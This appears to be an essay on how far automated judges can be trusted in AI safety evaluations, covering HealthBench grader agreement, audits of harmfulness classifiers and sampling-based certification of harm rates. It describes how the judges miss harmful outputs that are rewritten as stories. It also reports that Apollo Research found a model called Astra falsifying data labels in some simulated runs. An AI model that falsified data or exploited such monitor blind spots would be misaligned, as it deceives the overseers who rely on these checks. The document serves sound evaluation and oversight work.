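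The Astra card instead uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. The second is probably easier to grade because the grader knows which statement to look for, although the user may have been wrong. The card's hallucination section gives no figure for agreement between the grader and people. OpenAI warns that the error rates aren't estimates for normal use.

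### HealthBench

HealthBench provides much more information about its grader. It breaks the evaluation of an answer into criteria, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. OpenAI also released 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had made the same decision. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

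*MeditronFO* repeated the comparison with Gemma-4-31B, an open model. It used macro F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. Gemma scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports the reverse order on a subset of 52 conversations, with 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders and 0.728 for the physicians.

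Matching a physician is a low standard here, because physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be chance, and kappa between them is only about 0.36. They disagreed more often, 25.8% of the time, on whether an answer handled a possible emergency properly.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, but they estimate that this amounts to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass answers. A pass rate based on one physician's labels could easily be off by that much, which is enough to change whether a model clears a 95% threshold. Averaging over many physicians removes most of this effect.

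Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test cases with fuller context and clearer wording could therefore reduce disagreement a little, but these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

A scoring rule can also change how models rank even if every label stays the same. Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. Astra scored 56.9 before the adjustment, below GPT-5.5 (58.4) and GPT-5.6 Terra (58.7), but was first with 58.3 after it.

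Some benchmarks state in advance what their grader must achieve. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. Stating a rule is good practice, but the second criterion is easier to meet with fewer answers, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the grader might make different errors on another model's answers.

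### Two audits of harmfulness judges

Two studies compare automated judges of harmful content directly with human judgments. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless model outputs as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. This changed the style of the outputs but not how harmful they were. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels almost perfectly.

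The table gives the error rates of four judges on the originals and the story versions. Each two percentage points correspond to one output.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed: original | Story | False alarms: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

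The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful outputs when they were written as stories, but bulleted lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on both the style and the judge.

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 5% of the time, but one tends to write in a narrative style. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 25% of the plain model's answers as harmful and 17% of the narrative model's. The narrative model would look a third safer, mostly because the classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless answers when they are written as stories. A similar change of style can happen between model generations. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests outright, but trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where possible, so a grader may not make the same errors on both.

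*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labeled 6,642 outputs from four open models given adversarial versions of harmful requests. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four judges were right little more than half the time on average (the paper gives both 57% and 53%). The judges often made the same mistakes. When three judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too.

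These figures don't apply to all model outputs, because people labeled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The labeled set therefore included few of the clear refusals that judges handle easily. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and a second judge is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy is about 97%, but it is barely better than chance on the flagged outputs, which determine the reported rate of harm.

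The paper also misreports the split of its labels, listing 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts give the opposite percentages. The counts are probably right, since the paper states that higher harm ratings were rarer. If so, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct by the human standard.

The researchers corrected the reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of StrongREJECT's flags that people had confirmed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

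Both audits used judges that are small and old by late-2026 standards. Today's best models would probably do better, and the developers of Astra and GPT-5 could measure how much better by running the same tests on their own graders.

### The case for using judges anyway

Human review also has serious problems. The physicians often disagreed with each other on HealthBench, and OpenAI found that people overlooked factual errors that its grader had caught. People also can't read everything. At five minutes per attempt, reading what both models did in OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks would take about 9,000 hours.

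A judge with known errors can still find cases that people would never have reached. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for misuse. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

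Suppose one million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and these error rates hold. The model would flag 780 of the harmful conversations (78%) and 9,990 of the others (1%). Only 7% of the flags would be correct, but reviewers would have about 11,000 conversations to read instead of a million, and harmful ones would be 72 times as common among them as in the full set. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both models overlook don't count as misses.

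This is a strong argument for using a judge to screen outputs, but a weaker one for trusting it to certify a harm rate. Unreliable human labels make the judge's error rates less certain, along with any correction based on those rates.

### Screening, tracking change and certifying a threshold

The evidence best supports using an automated judge for screening, as long as people review the outputs it flags and a random sample of those it accepts. Without that sample, nobody would notice a kind of harm that the judge consistently misses.

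Judges can also track change between models if the gap is large and the judge, its prompt and the test cases stay the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, partly because graders change. Re-running the old model with the new grader solves that problem. People should also label a sample of both models' outputs.

People can't use a judge's raw score to certify that a harm rate is below a threshold, but a judge can reduce the number of outputs they need to read to certify it. In the example with 10,000 outputs, people could read the 244 flagged ones, confirm that 45 are harmful, and then read a random 600 of the other 9,756. If they find no harmful ones among the 600, which would happen about 73% of the time, up to 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, or about 49, could still be harmful. The total would then be at most 94 of the 10,000, which is below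 a 1% threshold. If people read the same number of outputs at random without the judge, they would typically find about four harmful ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate would be 1.1%.

An exact check is better still where one is possible. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra had falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs with a different prompt. The check's false-alarm rate was therefore almost certainly below 0.015%, which is low enough to make the 0.17% rate in the first set meaningful.

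### What a report should disclose

Besides the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the source and number of the human labels, a safety report should give:

- how many outputs the judge flagged, and how many of those people confirmed
- how many unflagged outputs people read, how they chose them, and how many were harmful
- the number of attempts per request, and whether one flag counts as a failure
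- the definition of harm that people used, and how often they agreed before discussing their labels
- whether the judge or a related model had a role in training the model under test
- any change to the judge or its prompt since the previous report

A report could state the central result of the example above in two sentences: "The judge flagged 244 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers confirmed 45 of those as harmful and found no harmful outputs in a random sample of 600 unflagged ones. The share of harmful outputs in this test was at least 0.45% and, with 95% confidence, no more than 0.94%."
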